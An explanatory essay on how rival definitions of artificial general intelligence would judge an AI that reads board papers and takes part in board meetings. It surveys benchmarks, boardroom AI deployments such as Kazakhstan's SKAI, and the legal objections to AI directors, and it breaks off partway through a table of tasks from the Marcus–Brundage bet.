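# Would an AI that reads board papers and contributes to meetings be artificial general intelligence? How definitions of AGI decide the answer

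## What the question asks and what a definition of AGI must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at or above the human level. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes its opposite, narrow AI, as showing intelligence only in specialised domains, as a chess program does. People in the field roughly agree on this much, but they disagree about how broad the ability must be, which humans set the level and how to test for it. Two well-informed people can therefore watch the same machine at work and reach different conclusions about whether it is AGI.

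A company's board of directors oversees its managers. Before each meeting the directors receive a pack of papers, often hundreds of pages of accounts, forecasts, risk reports and proposals, then question the managers and take decisions at the meeting. Suppose an AI system reads the pack and contributes to the discussion. That takes reading, arithmetic, some law and a fair idea of what the other people in the room want. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reported that boards already use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. The case is concrete enough to judge against each definition of AGI, though it has no official standing as a test.

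Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists, which shows why it is hard to say whether an AI that contributes to board meetings would qualify. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* then collected the views of several researchers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI came years ago with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He treats generality as separate from level of ability, so a barely articulate model can still be general, just as a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system would learn more from far less reading, without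 having to take in the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it does faster what he could have done anyway, but lacks a creative spark.

The three might agree about the quality of every comment Astra made in a board meeting, but Agüera y Arcas would still care about the variety of things it can do, Bach about the resources it needed to learn them, and Goertzel about whether any of them were original.

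### Models, agents and the origin of the word

An AI model is a program that takes an input, such as a document and a question, and computes an output. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which its developers adjust by training it on data. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. In a boardroom, the harness would load the papers, turn speech into text, store notes and send messages to the chair.

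An AI agent is, loosely, a model in a harness that pursues a goal over many steps. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the term has no widely accepted definition, and recent work treats being an agent as a matter of degree along five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) emphasises that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, directly affect the systems they connect to. A system that follows the company by itself for a year is plainly an agent, while one that comments on a board pack whenever a secretary uploads it is hardly one.

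A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Scores depend on the harness as well as the model, sometimes greatly. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions in words. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests.

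Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a factory to planning a battle. His definition did not require them to be conscious.

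Goertzel learned of that paper only years later. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and could not settle on a title. The working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

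The name that caught on came from a search for a book title. People who wanted to build thinking machines rallied around it when many colleagues thought the idea cranky, and for that purpose it didn't need to specify what a machine must do to qualify. Goertzel regards "general" as a problem word, because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others, and he told Musser that the human level is an arbitrary point. Gubrud's definition was more concrete, but it combined a comparison with the brain, an ability to use knowledge and a capacity to replace workers, and a machine could have one of these without the others.

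### The choices inside a definition

An operational definition specifies what to observe or measure to decide whether a term applies. For example, a hot day could be defined as one when the temperature is above 30 degrees in the shade at noon. Alan Turing made the best-known move of this kind in AI when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a conversation game that a judge could score.

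"Human-level intelligence" is not specific enough to test as it stands. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot support a theoretical definition. Humans differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, so the paper finds no fixed point of comparison. It adds that human competence is adapted to a narrow range of tasks, so a machine could match it without being general in any formal sense. This argument seems right about theory but too strong for practice. Someone who names the humans, the tasks and the conditions can run the comparison, much as an examiner can mark a driving test without a theory of driving, although someone else could reasonably name different ones.

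The choice with the widest consequences is the unit of achievement, which can be a test passed, work done, an ability shown or a skill learned. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts the rival definitions by this unit. For the board-meeting system, one could count useful comments, hours of paid work saved, scores on separate tests of memory and reasoning, or the number of old board packs it needed before its comments became useful. A system that needed a million packs might do very well on the first measure and very badly on the last.

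A definition must also settle which human the AI is compared with. This could be a median adult, a top expert, or the well-educated adult that *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses. The choice matters for board work because most adults have never had to analyse a set of group accounts. A system could easily do the job better than the median adult and still contribute less than anyone else on the board.

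A definition of AGI can limit the range of tasks to board papers, or extend it to all desk work or to everything people do with their minds. People have long disagreed about whether it should also include physical tasks. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and play office politics, as well as grease a car and have a fight. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its actuators. If a definition includes physical work, even excellent performance in board meetings is not enough to qualify an AI as AGI.

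A threshold is the minimum score a system needs to count as AGI. If a definition uses several scores, it also needs an aggregation rule to combine them into one. Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 on four abilities and 0 on a fifth. Its average is 76 and its lowest score is 0. With a threshold of 75, the system is AGI if the rule uses the average, but falls far short if the rule uses the lowest score.

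Conditions cover time, tools, cost and help, of which help is the hardest to define. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that when people choose a model's prompt or decide which documents it should retrieve, they have only moved the human contribution elsewhere. By that standard, a company secretary who picks the papers for the system is doing part of its job. But human directors get the same service, so a fair comparison would give both the same pack and the same staff. Many published comparisons of people and machines aren't this careful.

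The last choice is whether to judge the model alone or the model with its harness. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much the results can differ. It is also not always clear where one system ends. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal OpenAI model produced the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, while Astra formalised and verified it. A board-meeting system might likewise use one model to listen, another to check the accounts and another to talk. Judging these models together makes sense if the question is what the board gets for its money, but it is less obvious that a group of specialised models should count if the question is whether anybody has built a general mind.

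### Four versions of the board-meeting system

"Contributes to board meetings" covers jobs of very different difficulty. It helps to give them names.

The *reader* receives the board pack before the meeting and returns written comments. It has to understand long documents, check figures against each other and know a lot about business. It also has to notice what is missing, because boards meet only periodically and rely heavily on the information managers choose to present (Jørgensen and Heide, 2026, *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*). But it can take its time, and a person can discard its bad comments before anyone else sees them.

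The *participant* speaks in the live meeting, where nobody reviews its remarks before others hear them. It must follow several voices, tell a settled point from an open one, change its view when the finance director gives a good answer, and stay silent when it has nothing to add. Hendrycks and colleagues list natural conversation, without long delays or excessive interruptions, separately from reading and writing, and a system could easily be excellent at one and very bad at the other.

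The *continuing member* follows the company for a year and learns. If the chief executive promises in March that a new plant will open by autumn, then in October the continuing member should recall the promise, know that the same executive was late last time, and have worked out which colleague to believe about construction. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), a note from the research firm, concedes that present models do not adapt to someone's preferences over months or build the shared context that a colleague has. Forrester still calls Astra AGI because it meets the first of four stages in the firm's own definition. An important question is whether a file of notes in the harness would meet the requirement to learn. Looking up an old minute is not obviously the same as having learned from it, though many human directors also rely on their notes.

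The *voting director* votes and is legally accountable for the result. In the United States, directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to be reasonably informed when they decide, and a duty of oversight, which requires them to maintain a reporting system that reveals serious risks. Mondaq's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* suggests that AI can help directors meet both duties but cannot meet either one for them. The voting role therefore mostly adds a requirement of legal status, because shareholders must be able to remove the director and courts must be able to hold the director liable. A person of ordinary ability has this status from the day of appointment, and more intelligence would not give it to an AI.

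### One set of facts, two verdicts

Imagine a participant about which all observers agree on the following:

- It comments on any board pack as usefully as an experienced director, and holds its own in live discussion.
- On written tasks in law, finance, medicine and engineering it does as well as a good graduate.
- It carries nothing over from one meeting to the next unless the company secretary reloads the old notes.
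- It can do no physical work.

The two definitions applied here are both based on completed tasks, exclude physical work, and apply to the model together with its harness, but they differ in four choices.

| Choice | Permissive definition | Demanding definition |
|---|---|---|
| Reference human | Median adult | Well-educated adult |
| Range of tasks | Desk tasks that fit into a day | All mental work, including learning a job over months |
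| Threshold | As good on most tasks | As good on every kind of task |
| Conditions | Staff may reload notes | No help from staff |
| Verdict | AGI | Not AGI |

The system is the same in every column, but some rows affect the verdict more than others. Raising the reference human in the permissive definition to a well-educated adult leaves the verdict at "yes", because the system already matches graduates. So does making the threshold strict, because tasks that fit into a day never expose the missing memory. Adding months-long learning to the range but keeping "most tasks" also leaves it at "yes", because the good scores outweigh the bad one. The verdict becomes "no" only if the definition combines the wider range with the strict threshold and also bans the secretary's notes, or at least doesn't count them as learning. People arguing over these two verdicts would be disagreeing about whether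 one agreed weakness should be disqualifying, even if they sounded as if they disagreed about machine intelligence in general.

### Enough for AGI, or required for it?

A test is sufficient for AGI if every system that passes it is AGI, and necessary if every AGI would pass it. People arguing about the board-meeting system often confuse the two.

The argument that good board work is sufficient for AGI relies on an analogy with people. Someone who does well on a board can almost certainly also plan a journey, learn a card game and talk a friend out of a bad idea. Machine abilities may not go together in the same way, so an AI's success in meetings may reveal less about what else it can do. Agüera y Arcas suggests, however, that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much broader capacity. This fails in humans, since people with brain damage can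 lose their words and still do mathematics or play chess, but he argues that language models have no clear line between linguistic ability and reasoning. If board work were AGI-complete in the same sense, doing it well would be enough for an AI to count as AGI.

An AI that could read board papers and contribute to meetings at an unfamiliar company, with no special preparation, might be artificial general intelligence. But a developer could also tune a model on thousands of old board papers and build a harness for this one job, and that system might do the job while being useless at nearly everything else. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, similarly warns against reading a near-perfect score on it as proof of AGI. How the system was prepared matters about as much as whether it can do the job, and an observer in the boardroom cannot see that preparation.

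Most versions of the case seem even less plausible as requirements for AGI. If the reference human is a median adult, a definition cannot require skill with company accounts that most adults lack. An AI may fail as a voting director only because the law reserves the seat for people. The participant's live speech is also a doubtful requirement, since nobody would deny that a person who could contribute only in writing has general intelligence. The most plausible requirement is the continuing member's ability to learn a job by doing it. Very few adults would be useful on a board immediately, but nearly all have learned some job over a year, and a machine that could not do so would lack an ability that ordinary people have.

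## What AI systems do with board papers and in board meetings today

In 2014 the venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm called VITAL a seat on its board and a vote on investments. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, VITAL was in practice a faster data analyst, and the human directors weighed its recommendations. Boards now use language models, which can read the same board papers as the directors and answer questions about them. There is good evidence on how these newer systems handle reading, but patchy evidence on live discussion and almost none on learning over time. One company has also given an AI system a vote, which led to a legal dispute.

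### Reading the board pack

In the summer of 2024, researchers at the business school INSEAD spoke with more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads from companies including Nestlé and Shell. Very few had made AI part of their board work, and those few mostly treated it as a well-read assistant. A Swiss chair ran his papers through ChatGPT before meetings to generate questions and options for discussion. An Austrian chair used a language model to simulate how a proposed acquisition might turn out, which helped the board decide that the deal was too risky. A chair in the Netherlands gave Claude four conclusions her board had reached. It confirmed three, and the board debated the fourth again. These accounts come from satisfied users, so they are weak evidence of accuracy, but they show that experienced directors found the comments worth acting on.

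Birchall reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest firms on the London Stock Exchange, to acknowledge using an AI agent for boardroom work. Its executives and directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and analyse material before important meetings, and to counter their own biases.

Diligent, which makes software for sharing board documents and running meetings, has built a bot it presents as an AI Board Member. Its chief executive, Brian Stafford, told Birchall that clients ask for AI specialists, such as an expert on the Middle East, to fill gaps in their directors' knowledge. At one company that often buys others, a director has an AI argue against every deal, which spares the humans an awkward job. Another chief executive, at least half joking, told Stafford that he would immediately replace a couple of his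 directors with the bot, and asked whether it could cost half of what he paid them.

Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers about 30,000 board meetings a year in 25 countries, describes a more modest role for AI. She says that for now it mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes. She is probably a better guide to the typical boardroom than a vendor describing its keenest clients. In nearly all these cases the system is a reader, because a person asks for its comment, reads it and decides whether anyone else will hear it.

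### An AI board against six human boards

The most direct comparison between machines and directors is an experiment led by Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School, which Harvard Business Review published in November 2025 as *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes how six boards of human executives and one made up entirely of AI agents considered the same business issue with the same agenda. The format was a two-hour meeting with a transcript. The Harvard Business Review abstract adds that the agents processed the papers instantly, followed standard board procedure and interacted on their own through a structured memory system.

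The human boards assessed themselves afterwards. Independent human experts and AI assessors also rated all seven boards on eight criteria: decision quality, how practical the decisions were to implement, collective learning, directors' participation, use of facts, fairness and inclusiveness, depth of exploration, and the chair's performance.

The AI board did better in almost every way. On decision quality, both the human and the AI assessors said that the human boards kept returning to their options without settling on a clear strategy, whereas the AI board reached definite resolutions and, according to one assessor, set out contingencies and next steps. On implementation, the experts found that the humans rarely turned a strategy into concrete targets, while the AI board matched its plans to the resources available. The AI board also made better use of facts. Its agents cited figures from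 the papers and reconciled discrepancies as they went along, whereas the humans had engaged little with the papers. The abstract also reports a clear lead for the AI board on inclusiveness.

Its weakness was in relationships and culture. The assessors thought it struggled with the informal and interpersonal side of governance, and the abstract mentions trust-building and empathy in particular.

One reason to be careful with this result is that there was only one AI board. The six human boards give some idea of how much human boards vary, but a single run can't show how much the agents vary, and the same models might have produced a much worse meeting on a second attempt. This would be easy to check, since running the agents again doesn't require recruiting more executives.

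The case was also a simulation. The executives would never have to answer for their decision, so they had less reason to study the papers, while software processes the whole pack whatever the stakes. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the gap in preparation. Some gap probably exists on real boards too, because Stern notes that real directors also get unwieldy packs that they may lack the time or inclination to read properly.

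The AI assessors may have favoured text that resembled their own. The human experts agreed on decision quality, so it is hard to attribute the result to that bias alone. A bigger problem is that Stern does not report whether the assessors knew which board was artificial. Hiding the names might not have helped much, since a transcript in which every speaker cites figures and nobody loses track of the discussion would be easy to spot.

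The criteria mostly concern how well a board deliberated, and none of them measures whether its decision would have made money. An older simulation, run by Cambridge researchers in 2024, did measure financial results. In it, 344 people and the language model GPT-4o played the chief executive of a car company. The people included college students and senior executives at a South Asian bank. According to Entrepreneur, the goal was to raise the company's market value for as long as possible before a virtual board fired them. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), the AI beat the humans on profitability and market share but faltered when events were unpredictable. The virtual board also fired it sooner. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about current systems, but it does show that good analysis doesn't always lead to good results over time.

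The board-meeting system's most important limitation is that its AI agents talked only to each other. They never had to interrupt a human chair, interpret a silence or persuade a sceptical finance director. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can turn a board pack into a well-argued decision, but much weaker evidence that it can take part in a meeting of people.

### Knowing when to speak

A meeting participant must decide at every turn whether to speak. *Meeting Delegate* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents the first benchmark for this decision. A language model stands in for an absent person. It receives the transcript so far, along with a note of what that person wants from the meeting and what they are willing to share. It then either makes a remark or stays silent.

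The researchers cut off 61 transcripts of real project meetings at 846 points where the person the model was representing had spoken next. That person had been responding to an explicit cue in 31% of these cases and an implicit one in 55%, and had chimed in without a cue in the rest. In another 294 cases, the researchers tested whether the model would correctly stay silent when representing someone who had no part in the exchange.

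GPT-4 and GPT-4o were right roughly 70% to 80% of the time, both when they should have spoken and when they should have kept quiet. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more cautious. It kept quiet in about 90% of the cases where it should have, but missed many chances to speak. In about 60% of cases, the models' remarks included at least one main point that the real person had made. For most models, about 40% of the content matched the real reply, about 30% came from the briefing but did not belong at that moment, and much of the rest repeated the transcript. The models invented only about 5%.

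When the researchers replaced the absent person's name with a similar-sounding word, a common speech recognition error, GPT-4o's response rate to explicit cues fell from 94% to 68%. They also tried the system live, in a five-minute project update with three people who followed a script. GPT-4o took about five seconds to respond, long enough for a real discussion to move on.

*Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem of AI delegates missing chances to speak. It used recordings of 137 meetings in which four people play a team designing a remote control, and identified 1,126 occasions when one participant had made a substantive point. A delegate was credited if it made the same point within a five-turn window, without inventing anything or repeating what others had settled. GPT-4o, given only the transcript and a briefing, stayed silent on about half of these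 occasions.

Their own system, CAPA, puts the same model in a more elaborate harness. After each turn it updates a structured record of the current topic, the decisions and open questions, each person's position, the points already covered and who has the floor. It then decides whether to speak and which point to make before choosing the words. In one example the group asks whether there are lights beneath the remote control's buttons. The record shows that the question is open, that the briefing has an unused point about where to put the lights, and that the absent designer is the best person to answer. The simpler delegate stays silent, but CAPA suggests putting the lights around or within the buttons, which is what the real designer said next.

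| Share of occasions | Transcript-only delegate | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Made the person's point in time | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke but earned no credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Stayed silent | 51.4% | 2.5% |

Both delegates earned credit about 54% of the times they spoke. CAPA spoke twice as often as the simpler delegate and so earned credit twice as often. This is an improvement, because the openings that the simpler delegate passed up were presumably harder, but almost half of CAPA's remarks earned no credit. CAPA did better on ten recordings of real research meetings, earning credit on 73.6% of occasions, though the sample was small.

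In both benchmarks, a delegate earns credit by saying what the absent person said. That suits a delegate, but a director's best comment may be one that nobody else in the room would have made, and the benchmarks would score it as a miss. They also replay old transcripts, so nobody reacts to what the delegate says, and it can't lose an argument or learn from a reply. *MeetBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark for real-time meeting assistants, scores accuracy, usefulness to the person asking, conciseness, structure and completeness, but not whether the assistant can judge when to speak.

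The main results in Hu's and Khan's papers probably understate what current models can do, because they come from models released in 2024 or earlier, more than two years before GPT-6 Astra. But Khan and colleagues found that a longer stretch of raw transcript did not make up for removing the structured record, so part of the difficulty lies in the software around the model.

### An observer in Abu Dhabi and a vote in Astana

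In 2024, International Holding Company, an investment company in the United Arab Emirates, created the post of AI observer on its board for Aiden Insight, a virtual human developed by the technology company G42. According to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), Aiden monitors the live discussion, identifies its themes and can offer data, solutions and new ideas. The minutes record its contributions, but it has no vote. INSEAD Knowledge warns that tools of this kind handle nuance poorly, cannot argue for their recommendations and often avoid contentious debates. These are serious faults in a participant because a board most needs its members' contributions when they disagree.

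Kazakhstan's government, the only shareholder of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board on 26 September 2025. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) introduces SKAI as a digital independent member with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, and the fund loaded it with board documents going back to 2008.

According to the official account of SKAI's first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's support for domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year, with purchases reaching 721 billion tenge. It also predicted that the fund would comfortably exceed its purchasing plan, partly because of a deal for locomotives. These contributions are useful, but they are more like a manager's report than a director's questions about one.

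In January 2026 the fund's managing director for digitalisation explained how SKAI votes, according to *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) on the Kazakh news site BAQ.KZ. Each meeting has three to seven items, and SKAI produces an opinion on each and votes on that basis. It had voted for practically everything, as had the other members. That record can't show whether SKAI's opinions were any good, because a program that always voted yes would have almost the same record.

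It is also unclear how much of this happened in live discussion. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* lists SKAI as attending six of seven meetings in 2025. The board met in person only five times that year and handled its other 16 meetings by absentee voting, so SKAI must have cast some of its votes without discussion.

### Why the law reserves the seat for persons

TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported in January 2026 that Kazakhstan's financial regulator had objected to the appointment in a reply to an association of minority shareholders. Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person, meaning a human being, to be a director. The regulator said this rule binds every such company, whoever owns it. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement, freedom from conflicts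 of interest, and personal and fiduciary responsibility, which includes a duty to put the company's interests first.

The fund had relied on a separate law, under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, replies that this law settles only who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. He adds that directors may not delegate their work, yet people have to upload SKAI's papers, configure its part in meetings and perhaps sign its absentee ballots. Shareholders can challenge a board decision that breaches the law and harms their interests, so Ospanov advises investors dealing with the fund to consider getting written assurances of compensation.

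The rule is different in the Astana International Financial Centre, a special zone in Kazakhstan with its own company law, where a legal entity can be a director. A company has no mind of its own, so the rule doesn't require intelligence. But a company does have a legal identity that lets it own assets and lets a court order it to pay damages. SKAI has no such identity, so it would presumably be ineligible there too.

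Both rules exist so that somebody answers for the board's decisions. Directors have a reason to be careful because they could be sued or lose their careers, and shareholders have someone to pursue if they are not. McEnteggart told Birchall that a bot cannot bear personal responsibility in law, and that nobody can vouch that it is "fit and proper" to sit on a board. SKAI would have no savings or reputation to lose if it voted for a disastrous deal. Its independence is also doubtful, because a ministry of the government that appointed it owns the underlying model. The fund seems to have retreated on this point, since Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members, but the four it calls independent are all human.

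The regulator's reasoning was partly about ability, since professional judgement is an ability. But the regulator didn't test SKAI's judgement, and SKAI could become eligible without any change to its code if parliament amended Article 54 to admit software. If a definition of AGI required a lawful vote, whether a system met it would therefore depend partly on company law.

SKAI has remained on the board despite the objection. In mid-2026 *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft listing document for the fund's railway subsidiary, described it as an additional board member "on a pilot basis". Its future is uncertain for other reasons. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 the government appointed a new head of the fund, which has $96 billion in assets, and the president criticised its boards of directors as ineffective and called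 for comprehensive reform. SKAI may not be the only AI board member. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, though he called this very uncommon.

### Which of the four versions exist

AI that reads board papers exists, and for some boards it is already ordinary software. AI that takes part in meetings exists in a limited form, since Aiden and SKAI both contribute to real ones. There is no good evidence that an AI can keep up with human directors in an unscripted argument. The closest is a case report by Stadler and Reeves, *When AI Gets a Board Seat*. Over a year, they brought AI into the meetings of one company's executive team while the team made several strategic moves, and they concluded that AI is a valuable team member because it differs from humans. But they studied only one company, worked with its executive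 team rather than its board, and judged an experiment they were running themselves.

A system that attends meetings for a year is not a continuing member either, unless it learns from them. Samruk-Kazyna gives no evidence that SKAI's opinions have improved with experience. The fund's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes SKAI as analysing the history of decisions since 2008 and providing continuity. With that archive, SKAI could probably find a promise that an executive made in March, but we don't know whether it would trust the executive less in October if the promise was broken. There is therefore no proof yet that an AI can be a continuing member, though current technology may be closer to it than these deployments suggest.

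SKAI casts votes but cannot be held legally responsible for them, so it is not a full voting director. The definitions of AGI can be applied today to AI systems that read board papers capably and take part in meetings, though their skill in meetings with people is still largely unmeasured.

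## Tests built on a single task or a single job

The simplest definitions name one task and count any system that can do it as AGI. Every test of this kind relies on the same argument: the task needs general intelligence, the system does the task, so the system has general intelligence. The logic is valid, and observers can often check the second premise by watching the system. The main weakness is the first premise, which covers every possible way of doing the task, including ways nobody has invented yet. The usual evidence for it is that people use their general intelligence when they do the task.

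Chess shows how a test built on a single task can mislead. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else, though people had long treated good chess as a mark of a powerful mind. Alberto, in *GPT-6 Astra*, points out that a free app on a five-year-old phone would now beat Magnus Carlsen. The Chinese writer 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, recalls that Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and the Go program AlphaGo each briefly convinced people that general intelligence was close. Those people had assumed that a machine would have to do the task roughly as a person does.

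Later tests try to find a task that no narrow method could do.

### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 Turing proposed that a human interrogator exchange typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and try to tell which is which. He thought the machine would need to imitate people in almost any field of human activity, because the interrogator can change the subject at any time. A chess engine would fail when asked about anything other than chess.

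Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this game with 284 people, who were either students in San Diego or paid online participants. In each round, an interrogator chatted with both witnesses at once for up to five minutes and then picked the one they believed was human. Interrogators who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the machine about half the time.

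The researchers gave some models little more than background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also asked others to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak chatbot. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

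| Machine witness | Picked as human, 5 minutes | Picked as human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real human almost three times out of four, which is more than a pass requires. But they mostly didn't ask the sort of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their verdict. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human, so a model did better if it hid part of what it knew. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a system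 is, which is not the same as how intelligent it is.

It is also unclear who deserves credit for the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The researchers still count the result as a pass, partly because every AI system needs some instructions. They add that simple tricks can't fully explain it, because the machine must seem more human than the real person beside it. This second argument is a little weaker than it looks, because they also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if told to play a slangy 19-year-old.

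The Turing test rewards almost the opposite of what board work requires. A director who pretended not to understand the accounts would seem more human but be less useful, and an AI that admitted what it was would fail the test immediately, however clever it was. Passing the test in the form people have run is neither sufficient nor necessary for AGI, although some forecasting questions about AGI still include a longer version.

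### Coffee, a degree and a job

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested a physical test in which a machine goes into an unfamiliar home and makes a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, recognise the coffee maker, look for a mug and work out which button to press. Every version of the board-meeting system would fail because it has no body, but a paralysed person would fail too, so failure doesn't show a lack of general intelligence. Passing would also be doubtful proof of AGI, because a company could conceivably build a robot that copes with any kitchen and can do nothing else.

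Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as the human students and earn a degree. Because the courses are varied and take several years, a trick that works in one exam is unlikely to earn the degree. But a language model that had read the textbooks before it enrolled could pass many of the exams without learning anything at the university, so its degree would be evidence of what it knew but much weaker evidence that it could learn. The same problem would arise if a board-meeting system commented shrewdly on a famous company that featured heavily in its training data.

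Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass it, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. He reasoned that real human-level AI would necessarily be able to automate most paid work. He wanted general systems that could learn, and that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, and he opposed building a separate special-purpose machine for each job.

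However, Nilsson's measure doesn't enforce that preference, because a thousand specialised programs could each take over one job and raise the share without any of them being general. To test for AGI, it has to require one system to do all the jobs, or at least to be able to learn them.

AGI Society lists all three tests in its review of Astra, and notes that no empirical test for AGI has general acceptance.

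### Several days of undisclosed work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a test in which the subject, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The judge doesn't reveal the work in advance, so developers can't build a machine just for that job. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

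Ng objects to fixed benchmarks because developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly, and because each one covers only a small part of intelligence. He objects to the Turing test because it rewards deception. At the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the test, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. He also has a practical motive, because he thinks companies justify claims of imminent AGI by lowering the standard for it, and that this misleads students choosing a field and chief executives choosing investments. He would regard it as a good result if every system failed a public contest.

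The test's reliability depends heavily on how many jobs the judge sets, which Ng doesn't specify. Suppose a system can do half of all remote jobs as well as a skilled person. It has a 50% chance of passing if the judge picks one job at random, but only a one in 32 chance if the judge picks five and requires success at all of them. A system that can do 90% of remote jobs would still pass all five about 59% of the time. A handful of surprise jobs therefore distinguishes fairly general systems from those that can do only half of remote jobs much better than a single job does, and it takes far less work than testing every occupation.

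The nearest published results come from fixed sets of office tasks. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Neither benchmark includes the days of training and feedback in Ng's test, so the scores don't show whether Astra would pass, but they suggest that in September 2026 it would have had difficulty with many of the possible jobs.

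### Ten tasks and a rule of eight

Another way to rule out narrow methods is to require success at several very different tasks. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published the terms of a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if AI manages eight, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses if it doesn't. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

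They describe four of the tasks as ones an ordinary adult might manage, two as expert work, and four as close to the limits of what the most proficient humans can do. Their list appears to follow that order.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
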